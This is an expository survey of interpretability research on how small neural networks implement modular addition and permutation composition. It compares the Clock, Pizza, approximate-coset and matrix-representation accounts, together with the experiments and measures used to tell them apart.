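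The networks in these experiments did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising). With enough training data, the delay before generalising disappeared. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. They induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

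Nanda calls the algorithm unexpected, but his paper does not compare it with an earlier explanation, and Power and colleagues had already seen the circle. The algorithm, known as the Clock, matters here mainly as a hypothesis that results from other networks later contradicted.

### A network the Clock did not fit

In a transformer, attention can supply the multiplication that the Clock needs. A head multiplies the content of each position by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, investigated what happens when attention can't do this. They trained transformers with n = 59 and varied a setting α, the attention rate, which replaces a head's matrix of attention weights M with

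M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. At α = 1 attention works normally. At α = 0 the weights are the same for every input, so the heads can only add the two numbers' vectors together before passing them to the MLP.

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two main examples, Model A, with constant attention, and Model B, with normal attention. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles in their embeddings. The embeddings alone would suggest that both models used the Clock algorithm, but Model A behaved in two ways that the Clock could not explain.

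One anomaly was in the gradients, which measure how a logit responds to small changes in an input vector. The Clock multiplies the two inputs, so the effect of a small change to either input's vector depends on the other input, and the two gradients should generally differ. They differed in Model B but were almost identical in Model A.

The other anomaly was in the logits of the correct answers. When c is correct, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1 for every pair of numbers, so the Clock should give every correct answer the same logit. But Model A's correct logits varied strongly with the difference a − b, and were roughly equal for all pairs with the same difference.

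### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues explained both anomalies with an algorithm that averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a point at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. To get the angle of the sum, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint. The resulting score for c is

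logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's formula with one extra factor. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in, hence the name Pizza.

For 7 + 8 with n = 12, the two points are (−0.87, −0.50) and (−0.50, −0.87). Their midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225°. Doubling this gives 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, so the answer is again 3. The numbers 4 and 11 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling 45° also gives 90°, but this midpoint is much closer to the centre, so the right answer gets a much lower score.

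| Sum | Clock: added angles | Clock: score of right answer | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza: score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 210° + 240° = 90° | 1 | 225°, 0.97 from centre | 0.97 |
| 4 + 11 = 3 | 120° + 330° = 90° | 1 | 45°, 0.26 from centre | 0.26 |
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 0° + 180° = 180° | 1 | at the centre | 0 |

Model A's confidence depended on a − b because of the extra factor. The gradients match because the model averages the two vectors, so a small change to either one moves the midpoint in the same way.

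To compare the formulas, Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99.2 per cent of the variation in all the logits, compared with about 75.5 per cent for the Clock formula. The Clock formula still fit fairly well, so its fit would have been weak evidence for it without another formula for comparison.

### Opposite numbers

The last row of the table shows the Pizza algorithm's main weakness. With n = 12, the points for 0 and 6 are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to (0, 0). The points for 1 and 7 also average to (0, 0), as do those for 3 and 9, although the three pairs have different sums (6, 8 and 0). The midpoint (0, 0) has no angle to double, and later layers can't use this circle to separate the pairs because all three produce the same midpoint.

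When n is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. Model A had circles at frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the extra factor is only 0.03, but the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network adds the scores from several circles, so it can correctly answer pairs that any one circle gets wrong. With a single circle, Model A answered only 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for some values of a − b. With its three main circles, it reached 99.7 per cent. However, another passage of the paper gives 91.4 per cent for the six leading components of the embeddings, which should contain three circles.

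Other frequencies of this kind don't solve the problem for n = 12. There, 0 and 6 stay opposite at every odd frequency. At every even frequency they share a point, but so do all other numbers that differ by 6, so the Pizza can't decide whether the sum is 0 or 6. Model A contained an additional mechanism that would settle the matter. Each main circle had an accompanying circle at twice its frequency, where numbers that were nearly opposite lie close together. The score it gives to c is

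−(cos(wc), sin(wc)) · s,

where s is the midpoint on the accompanying circle and w still belongs to the main one. For 0 and 6, both numbers sit at 0° on the circle with k = 2, so s = (1, 0). The score is −cos(30° × c), which is highest at c = 6.

For numbers that are close together, such as 7 and 8, the accompanying circle gives the right answer a negative score, so it must count for less than the main circle. These circles hardly mattered in the fully trained Model A, which got only 16.7 per cent of sums right with them alone. They were more useful earlier in training. Removing one from a network trained for only 600 passes lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that accompanying circles form to correct the errors on opposite pairs, and that weight decay later removes them.

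### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues turned the two anomalies into measures so that they could classify many networks automatically. One measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to a's vector and its gradient with respect to b's, over random choices of a, b and c. It was 99.37 per cent for Model A and 33.36 per cent for Model B.

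Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the ratio

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

with spread measured as standard deviation. If the difference between the two numbers completely determines the logit, pairs with the same difference have no spread and q = 0. If the difference makes no difference to the logit, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers consider values up to 0.4 typical of the Pizza and higher values typical of the Clock.

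High gradient symmetricity is good evidence against the Clock but weaker evidence for the Pizza. A network with constant attention adds the two vectors first, so the gradients have to be nearly equal whatever happens afterwards. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat distance irrelevance as decisive for the Pizza. Even that measure detects a pattern in the output rather than a particular series of steps. They prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any weighted sum of the two numbers' sines and cosines that treats both numbers alike, and they define the Pizza by this pattern.

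They then trained many one-layer networks with attention rates between 0 and 1. Low rates mostly led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher attention rate. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number. Normal attention doesn't guarantee the Clock. After several attempts at eight times the usual width, they obtained a network with normal attention that was a Pizza by both measures, with gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent and distance irrelevance of 0.156.

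Some networks had intermediate values and seemed to contain both algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. But the two algorithms described only a minority of the trained networks. Clearly circular embeddings appeared in 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task, and in between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

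### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The Pizza avoids multiplying a by b, but it still has to double the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues give a simple way to do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute in pairs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which is never off by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then |x| − |y| approximates the cosine of the doubled angle, scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45° gives the sine. For 7 + 8, x and y are both −0.68, so the cosine is 0. The sine comes to |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 = 0.97. These are the coordinates of a point at 90°.

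Trained networks use more neurons and get a closer match. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues read the weights of 44 neurons that served a single circle and found that their combined output closely followed 8cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the original angle. For the transformers, they ran the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this test doesn't show how it does so.

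Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how by treating the MLP as a method of numerical integration. They studied transformers with constant attention and n = 59. Most neurons responded mainly to one frequency and wrote to the logits at the same frequency. Each had an input phase φ, which determines the midpoint angle at which it is most active, and an output phase, which determines the answers it favours. The output phase was almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

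ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ).

For 7 + 8 with n = 12, w(a + b)/2 is 225°. A neuron with φ = 135° is the most active, because 225° + 135° is a full turn. It raises the score for c = 3 the most, because 30° × 3 + 270° is also a full turn. Neurons with phases of 105° and 165° are slightly less active. They raise the scores for 5 and 1 the most, respectively, but their combined effect is largest for 3.

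The sum over all neurons approximates an integral over φ, in the way that a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. A neuron's weight sets the width of its rectangle, and its phase determines where on the curve to read the height. The integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. To see why, write u for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU removes everything except the half-turn where cos u is positive, leaving cos u × cos(2u − w(a + b − c)). The second cosine expands into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels between positive and negative u, and the cosine part gives cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos u cos 2u, which is 2/3. The doubled output phase is essential, since it makes u drop out and leaves an expression that depends only on a + b − c.

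In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. They also derived limits on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on all inputs. These limits ranged from 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's size, which is tight enough to rule out complete failure but far above the actual error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors from unevenly spaced neurons cancel out. They trained 151 networks from different starting points, and the account describes many of them well, but not all. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in 78 of those the output phase was close to double the input phase at all the main frequencies.

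Other researchers have analysed the mechanism mathematically. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network for the task, with embedding weights that resemble those of the Pizza algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives the doubled phase from the training process in a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs. If a neuron's input weights form a wave with phase φ, each training step moves its output weights towards a wave with phase 2φ.

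Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in their constant-attention network's logits, compared with 86 per cent for the Pizza formula, which a pure Pizza would not produce. To find the cause, they split each neuron's output using ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the logits from the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for the Clock formula.

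The difference came from a weaker response that most neurons had at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits. When two numbers are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term supports the right answer just where the Pizza's own score is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues' accompanying circles give the same expression, although in their finished Model A those circles hardly affected the answers. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy, because they used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which would prune much less. With the correction included, a network that works by averaging produces logits very close to the Clock's, and some researchers have since argued that the two are a single algorithm.

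## Are the clock and the pizza two algorithms or one?

If the universality hypothesis is true, a researcher who works out how one network solves a task has learned something about many others trained on the same task. The Clock and the Pizza looked like a clear counterexample, because Zhong and colleagues had found both in nearly identical transformers. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that if small networks learn unrelated circuits for such a simple task, a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for any one task, and interpreting it could be hopeless.

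The number of frequencies also seemed to vary. Transformers used only a few, but researchers had found that some networks without attention used every available frequency, about n/2 of them.

Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja of McGill University led two papers arguing that these differences are superficial. The first, from May 2025, claims that all the networks follow one abstract algorithm. The second, from December, claims that the Clock and Pizza networks also represent the numbers in the same way.

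### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The first paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits arithmetic with a large modulus into arithmetic with smaller ones. For example, 40 + 61 modulo 91 can be worked out modulo 7 and modulo 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Divided by 7, both numbers leave a remainder of 5, and 5 + 5 = 10, which leaves 3. Divided by 13, they leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The answer must therefore leave 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17, 24, …) and 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36, 49, …). Because 7 and 13 have no common factor, only one number below 91 is in both lists. That number is 10, which matches the direct calculation, 40 + 61 = 101 = 91 + 10.

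Mathematicians call such sets cosets, and a wave of the right frequency can pick one out. With n = 66, the wave cos(2π × 11a/66) repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6. With n = 67, which is prime, the theorem can't be used to split the problem. But the wave at frequency 11 still almost repeats every 6 numbers, with a value of 1 at a = 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12.

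McCracken and colleagues call a run of such near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. For a frequency f that shares no factor with n, they define a step d such that f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. An approximate coset around c is then

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

with all numbers wrapping around at n. For n = 67 and f = 11, d is 61, which is the same as a step of 6 backwards.

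In the approximate version of the theorem, a network uses several frequencies. For each frequency, its neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain the sum. The network then outputs the number that best fits the cosets from all the frequencies.

The team first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever n could be factored. Early results seemed to support this, because the networks preferred frequencies that divide n. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not divide n, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency.

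### Simple neurons

The account depends on what each neuron receives before its ReLU is applied. A "simple neuron" receives

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R),

which is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency but possibly different phases. Its effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(2πfc/n + φ_L + φ_R). With n = 12 and f = 1, for example, a neuron with phases of −210° and −240° is most active for 7 + 8, and it raises the logit of 3 the most.

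N contains no product of the two waves, although the Clock needs such products. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that simple neurons are sufficient anyway. If n is an odd prime and the phases are random and independent, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The ReLU supplies the multiplication, because cutting off the negative part of a sum of two waves introduces products of them. This may explain why Nanda and colleagues could describe most neurons with formulas containing products, even if those neurons received only sums.

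McCracken and colleagues tested the form by replacing neurons in trained networks with fitted waves. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers across a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks for each combination. A combination counted as a success only if all ten networks still answered every sum correctly after the replacement. In MLPs, waves in a and b were enough in every layer across much of the range. In transformers they were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. Because the networks had to work with the replacements in place, this is better evidence than a good fit alone.

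In narrow networks, many neurons are not simple because they also respond at a second frequency, though this becomes rarer as the layers widen from 512 to 16,384 neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* independently reports a ReLU network in which each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a ReLU neuron trained alone, without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency. Training on modular addition therefore does not guarantee simple neurons, and researchers have to check for them in each kind of network.

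### How many frequencies a network needs

For a single frequency, the neurons together give each candidate c a score proportional to cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n). Adding up m frequencies gives the right answer a score of m, if all of them count equally. McCracken and colleagues calculated how large m has to be for every wrong answer to score lower by more than δm, where δ is a chosen fraction. If the frequencies are random, this happens with probability at least ρ when

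m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of n. If ρ is 1/2 and δ is about 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n. For n = 91, ln n is about 4.5, close to the number of frequencies the researchers found in trained networks. For n = 113, it is about 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

These matches are weak evidence because other values of ρ and δ give different numbers, and McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values describe real networks. Their proof is also partly heuristic, since it replaces each cosine with a parabola, an approximation they call "quite bad" for some of the values involved.

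Logarithmic growth is easier to test. The researchers counted the frequencies in MLPs for moduli n from 3 to 4,999, and in transformers with constant and normal attention for n up to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fit the counts closely in every architecture, so a thousandfold increase in n adds only a modest number of frequencies.

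The researchers also found that MLPs use all n/2 frequencies when they have one hidden layer and receive each number as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. If the MLP has a second hidden layer or learns its own embeddings, it uses only a handful of frequencies. The researchers could not explain this change.

They also trained 5,000 networks with n = 66 and found that all architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. They regard this as strong evidence for the approximate theorem. The result shows that the factors of n affect what networks learn, but it does not show how the networks combine the frequencies they favour.

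### A disc inside the Clock network

The second paper re-examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had trained and released online: Model A, their example of the Pizza, and Model B, their example of the Clock.

The inputs to the MLP should differ between the two algorithms. The Clock adds angles, which puts every pair of numbers on the edge of a circle, whereas the Pizza takes midpoints, which fill a disc.

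Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and recorded the inputs to each group's ReLUs for all 3,481 pairs with n = 59. They then applied principal component analysis to one group from each model. In both Model A and Model B, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc.

The 99 per cent figure alone doesn't rule out the Clock, because a circle also needs only two dimensions. The positions of the points matter more. In Model B they filled the inside of the circle, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together, as in Model A. Zhong and colleagues had used such dependence on a − b, measured in the logits, to identify the Pizza.

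For comparison, the researchers analysed two networks without attention. MLP-Add adds the vectors of the two numbers and feeds their sum to the MLP, while MLP-Concat joins them end to end first. MLP-Add also produced a disc, while in MLP-Concat four components each explained about a quarter of the variance.

### The disc-or-torus theorem

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a group of simple neurons with the same frequency can produce only these two shapes. They assume that the phases φ_L and φ_R have the same continuous distribution across neurons.

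Write θ_a for 2πfa/n and θ_b for 2πfb/n. If φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, the angle-addition identity gives

N = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Only φ differs between neurons, so the group contains just the two quantities in brackets. They are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, which gives the disc. If the phases are not equal, the group contains cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately. These four numbers place a on one circle and b on another, and together the two positions correspond to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus linearly onto the disc.

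Real networks can fall between the two cases. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle Δ, then by the same identity a fraction sin²(Δ/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. This is 1 per cent at about 11° and half at 90°. The group in Model B must therefore have had nearly equal phases, though not necessarily identical ones.

The theorem's assumption that the neurons are simple directly rules out the Clock, since no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can equal cos(θ_a + θ_b). The paper's claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" therefore depends on experiments.

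The researchers trained hundreds of networks with one hidden layer and recorded which pair of input numbers activated each neuron most. If a neuron has equal phases, the two numbers are the same. They were the same throughout MLP-Add, usually the same or close in both transformers, and often far apart in MLP-Concat. The researchers then compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The two transformers were 0.034 apart, a small but statistically significant difference, while their distances from MLP-Concat were 0.17 and 0.20.

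The other main test used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and one hollow. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated these numbers for networks with one to three hidden layers, training 100 of each type. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly had discs, while MLP-Concat had a torus. In later layers the shapes were discs or circles, and the logits approximated a circle.

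The method often misses small holes, which the researchers think explains why it reported discs in some logits. It can distinguish a filled disc from the thin circle the Clock predicts, but not reliably from a ring with a narrow hole.

### Does "the same algorithm" hold at every level?

McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues were describing the steps at each frequency. McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may compute a network's features. They compare the approximate theorem to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

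The Clock and the Pizza do agree at the level of the whole network, but that agreement is not very informative. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron following a sine wave fits their definition of an approximate coset. Adding up scores from several frequencies was also part of both algorithms from the start. They differed in how they computed the score at a single frequency, and the approximate theorem doesn't specify that step.

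Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and claim that the networks share this part too. In an appendix, they suggest that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes. But this map is modular addition written in terms of angles, so every network that places its inputs on circles and gets the sums right has to compute it, whatever its method. If an algorithm has to match a network's internal states, the different intermediate shapes are a reason to say that the algorithms differ.

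The disc has the Pizza's weakness with pairs of opposite numbers, whereas the torus keeps these pairs distinct. MLP-Concat can also go directly from the torus to a circle in the next layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may be universal in that they learn one shape or a linear projection of it. By that definition, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat count as the same even though one discards information that the other keeps.

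The case is stronger for the two transformers, since both have discs in the first layer. But in the networks with normal attention, a few first-layer neurons respond to a wave in a + b as well as to the usual sum of waves. This is the product the Clock requires, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute it to attention acting as a weak non-linearity. McCracken and colleagues' replacement tests suggest that networks can usually answer correctly without it. The image generator in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* forms such products before its MLP's non-linearity, so other networks may still use the Clock even if small transformers don't.

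Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to tell the algorithms apart. Neither measure always separated networks with constant attention from those with normal attention. But the distributions of gradient symmetricity were 0.775 apart, a distance the researchers call a "very strong difference" in a table but small in the text. Both types of transformer were also far from MLP-Add on these measures. In one caption, the researchers conclude that the transformers are "not performing vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the vector-addition disc in their main argument.

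Model B's behaviour is harder to explain. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy, unlike Model A's, did not depend on a − b. With three circles, it answered every sum correctly. A disc merges opposite pairs, so something else must separate them in Model B. It could be the few neurons that respond to a + b or the small part of the activity outside the disc, but the re-analysis does not establish which.

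Model B could also be a Pizza with corrections, like Yip and colleagues' network, which averaged its inputs but produced logits close to the Clock's. An interchange intervention could test this by moving a pair to another point on Model B's disc and checking whether the answer changes as it would under the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report no such test, so their evidence shows where the pairs lie but not how the rest of the network uses those positions.

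The same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a shorter and more cautious account in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both architectures contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock does not occur. The Pizza describes how these transformers begin the calculation, and the Clock formula describes the scores they approach at the end. On this account, Zhong and colleagues were wrong to treat Model B's logits as evidence of a separate first step, but it remains unclear how much normal attention changes the steps in between.

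### The names in later research

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers still use the original names. In August 2026, Memana cited their paper for "qualitatively different Clock and Pizza mechanisms". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) also applies the name Clock to a transformer that multiplies. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), Riemenschneider and Frank write that Nanda and colleagues' network uses the Clock, and add in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge in other setups.

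Riemenschneider and Frank trained transformers on the same 113 numbers in two artificial languages, each with its own tokens. When they removed the main Fourier directions, accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points in every network. This confirms that the networks depend on periodic features, but it cannot settle the dispute, because the Clock and the Pizza both need those features.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that universality extends beyond modular addition, with networks trained on other group operations also using cosets or approximate cosets. Their own experiments covered only modular addition. For permutations, they relied on earlier work that found coset circuits, and they did not test the groups in between.

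## What do networks learn for permutations and modular multiplication?

McCracken and colleagues relied on earlier work on permutations, in which two teams trained the same small network on the same task but published conflicting explanations of the algorithm it learned. A third team then examined how much could be proved about a network's accuracy from each explanation.

### Shuffling cards

Take five cards in a row, in places 1 to 5. A shuffle, or permutation, is a rule that says where the card in each place goes. Doing one shuffle and then another always amounts to a single shuffle. One shuffle moves nothing, and every shuffle has an inverse that undoes it. A set whose members combine in this way is a group. (In a chain of three, it also must not matter which neighbouring pair one combines first.)

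The numbers 0 to n − 1 form a group under modular addition, where the order of the inputs makes no difference, but the order of card swaps does matter. Swapping the cards in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, moves the card that started in place 1 to place 3. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

Three cards can be shuffled in six ways. Two of these shuffles leave the card in place 3 where it is. One moves nothing, and the other swaps the cards in places 1 and 2. Combining these two never produces a third, so they form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Following each with a swap of places 1 and 3 gives the two shuffles that move the card in place 3 to place 1. A shifted copy of a subgroup like this is called a coset. The three cosets here sort the six shuffles by where the card in place 3 ends up.

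There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and these permutations form the group S5. The networks receive two permutations as arbitrary tokens and have to output the permutation that results from combining them.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. A representation ρ of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights score each candidate c by

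logit(c) ∝ tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

For card shuffles, the simplest matrix has a 1 in row j and column i if the shuffle moves the card in place i to place j, and 0 everywhere else. The trace in the formula counts the cards that ab and c send to the same place. The trace is 5 when c is the right answer and at most 3 otherwise. The networks mostly used a 4 × 4 version of this matrix, the standard representation, whose trace is lower by 1. They also used the sign representation, a single number that is +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case of this method.

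Chughtai and colleagues checked each step in a network with 128 ReLU neurons. Its embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for each of the 16 entries of the standard matrix and one for the sign. The two traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. Of the neurons, 119 responded to the standard representation alone, 7 to the sign alone, and 2 never fired.

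The researchers could also recover ρ(ab), the standard matrix of ab, almost exactly from the neurons' activity. As predicted, removing the directions that held it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 of random guessing, while removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. One measurement looked less favourable, because ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons, compared with 76.7 per cent for the separate matrices of the two inputs.

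The team then studied seven groups, with both MLPs and transformers, and found the same signs of the algorithm in all of them. But 50 networks trained on S5 from different starting points varied in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form: networks use circuits from a common family, but which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

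### Circuits built on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), training 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six cards. When they plotted one neuron's input to its ReLU, they saw only a few distinct values. All shuffles in the same coset of a certain subgroup gave the same value.

To see how common this was, they went through all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 and found the best match for each neuron. The score for a neuron's input f and a subgroup H was

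C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over all shuffles),

which is 0 if f is constant on every coset. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth.

One of Stander and colleagues' examples shows what such a neuron does. It helps to determine whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first shuffle leaves this card in some intermediate place, and the second shuffle fills place 1 with the card from some intermediate place. The neuron adds one number for each:

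| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle leaves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle fills place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs 0. If the first shuffle leaves the card in place 4 and the second fills place 1 from place 2, the total is 4, so the neuron fires and lowers the scores of all answers that move the card from place 5 to place 1. If the places are swapped, the total is −4 and the ReLU cuts it to 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and together they identify every shuffle.

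Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the networks. Removing all neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both did not reduce it, as expected if only the cancellation matters. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a total of −4 would count as much as a total of 4. This lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

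They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Most of the earlier evidence was also compatible with cosets. An entry in the card matrix is 1 when a shuffle moves the card in place i to place j, and the shuffles that do this form a coset. Anyone searching a network for the entries of ρ(ab) will therefore also find its record of which cosets ab belongs to. The logits fit for the same reason. The trace counts the cards on which ab and c agree, and a network that adds up shared cosets counts nearly the same thing. The ablations are also compatible with cosets, because any network that answers correctly needs some activity that depends on ab, and removing it will ruin the answers. Chughtai and colleagues had tested where the information was and whether it mattered, but those tests could not show that the neurons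 computed it by multiplying matrices.

### What the two accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of single neurons were correct. Every network they examined had neurons that used only one representation and were also constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other, and neither explains how the neurons jointly compute the answer. For example, the coset account requires the numbers in the table to cancel when the places match, but many sets of numbers meet that requirement, and some would leave the network barely able to distinguish a match from a mismatch.

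Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. With four cards, the vectors would be the corners of a tetrahedron. A complete circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of these vectors. All of these neurons compare the vectors with the same fixed direction, which in terms of the cards means that they use the same five values v₁ to v₅ for the intermediate places.

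For the standard representation of S5, their formula for the circuit then simplifies, apart from scaling, to

logit(c) = K − (5/4) × Σ max(0, v_needed − v_actual),

where the sum runs over the five cards and K is the same for every candidate. For each card, v_actual is the value of the place where the first shuffle leaves it. The other value, v_needed, belongs to the place where the card would have to be for the second shuffle to take it where c says. If c is right, these are the same place for every card and the penalty is zero. If c is wrong, some cards would have to be elsewhere. The needed places are the actual ones in a different order, so if the five values all differ, at least one card needs a higher value than it has, and c loses points.

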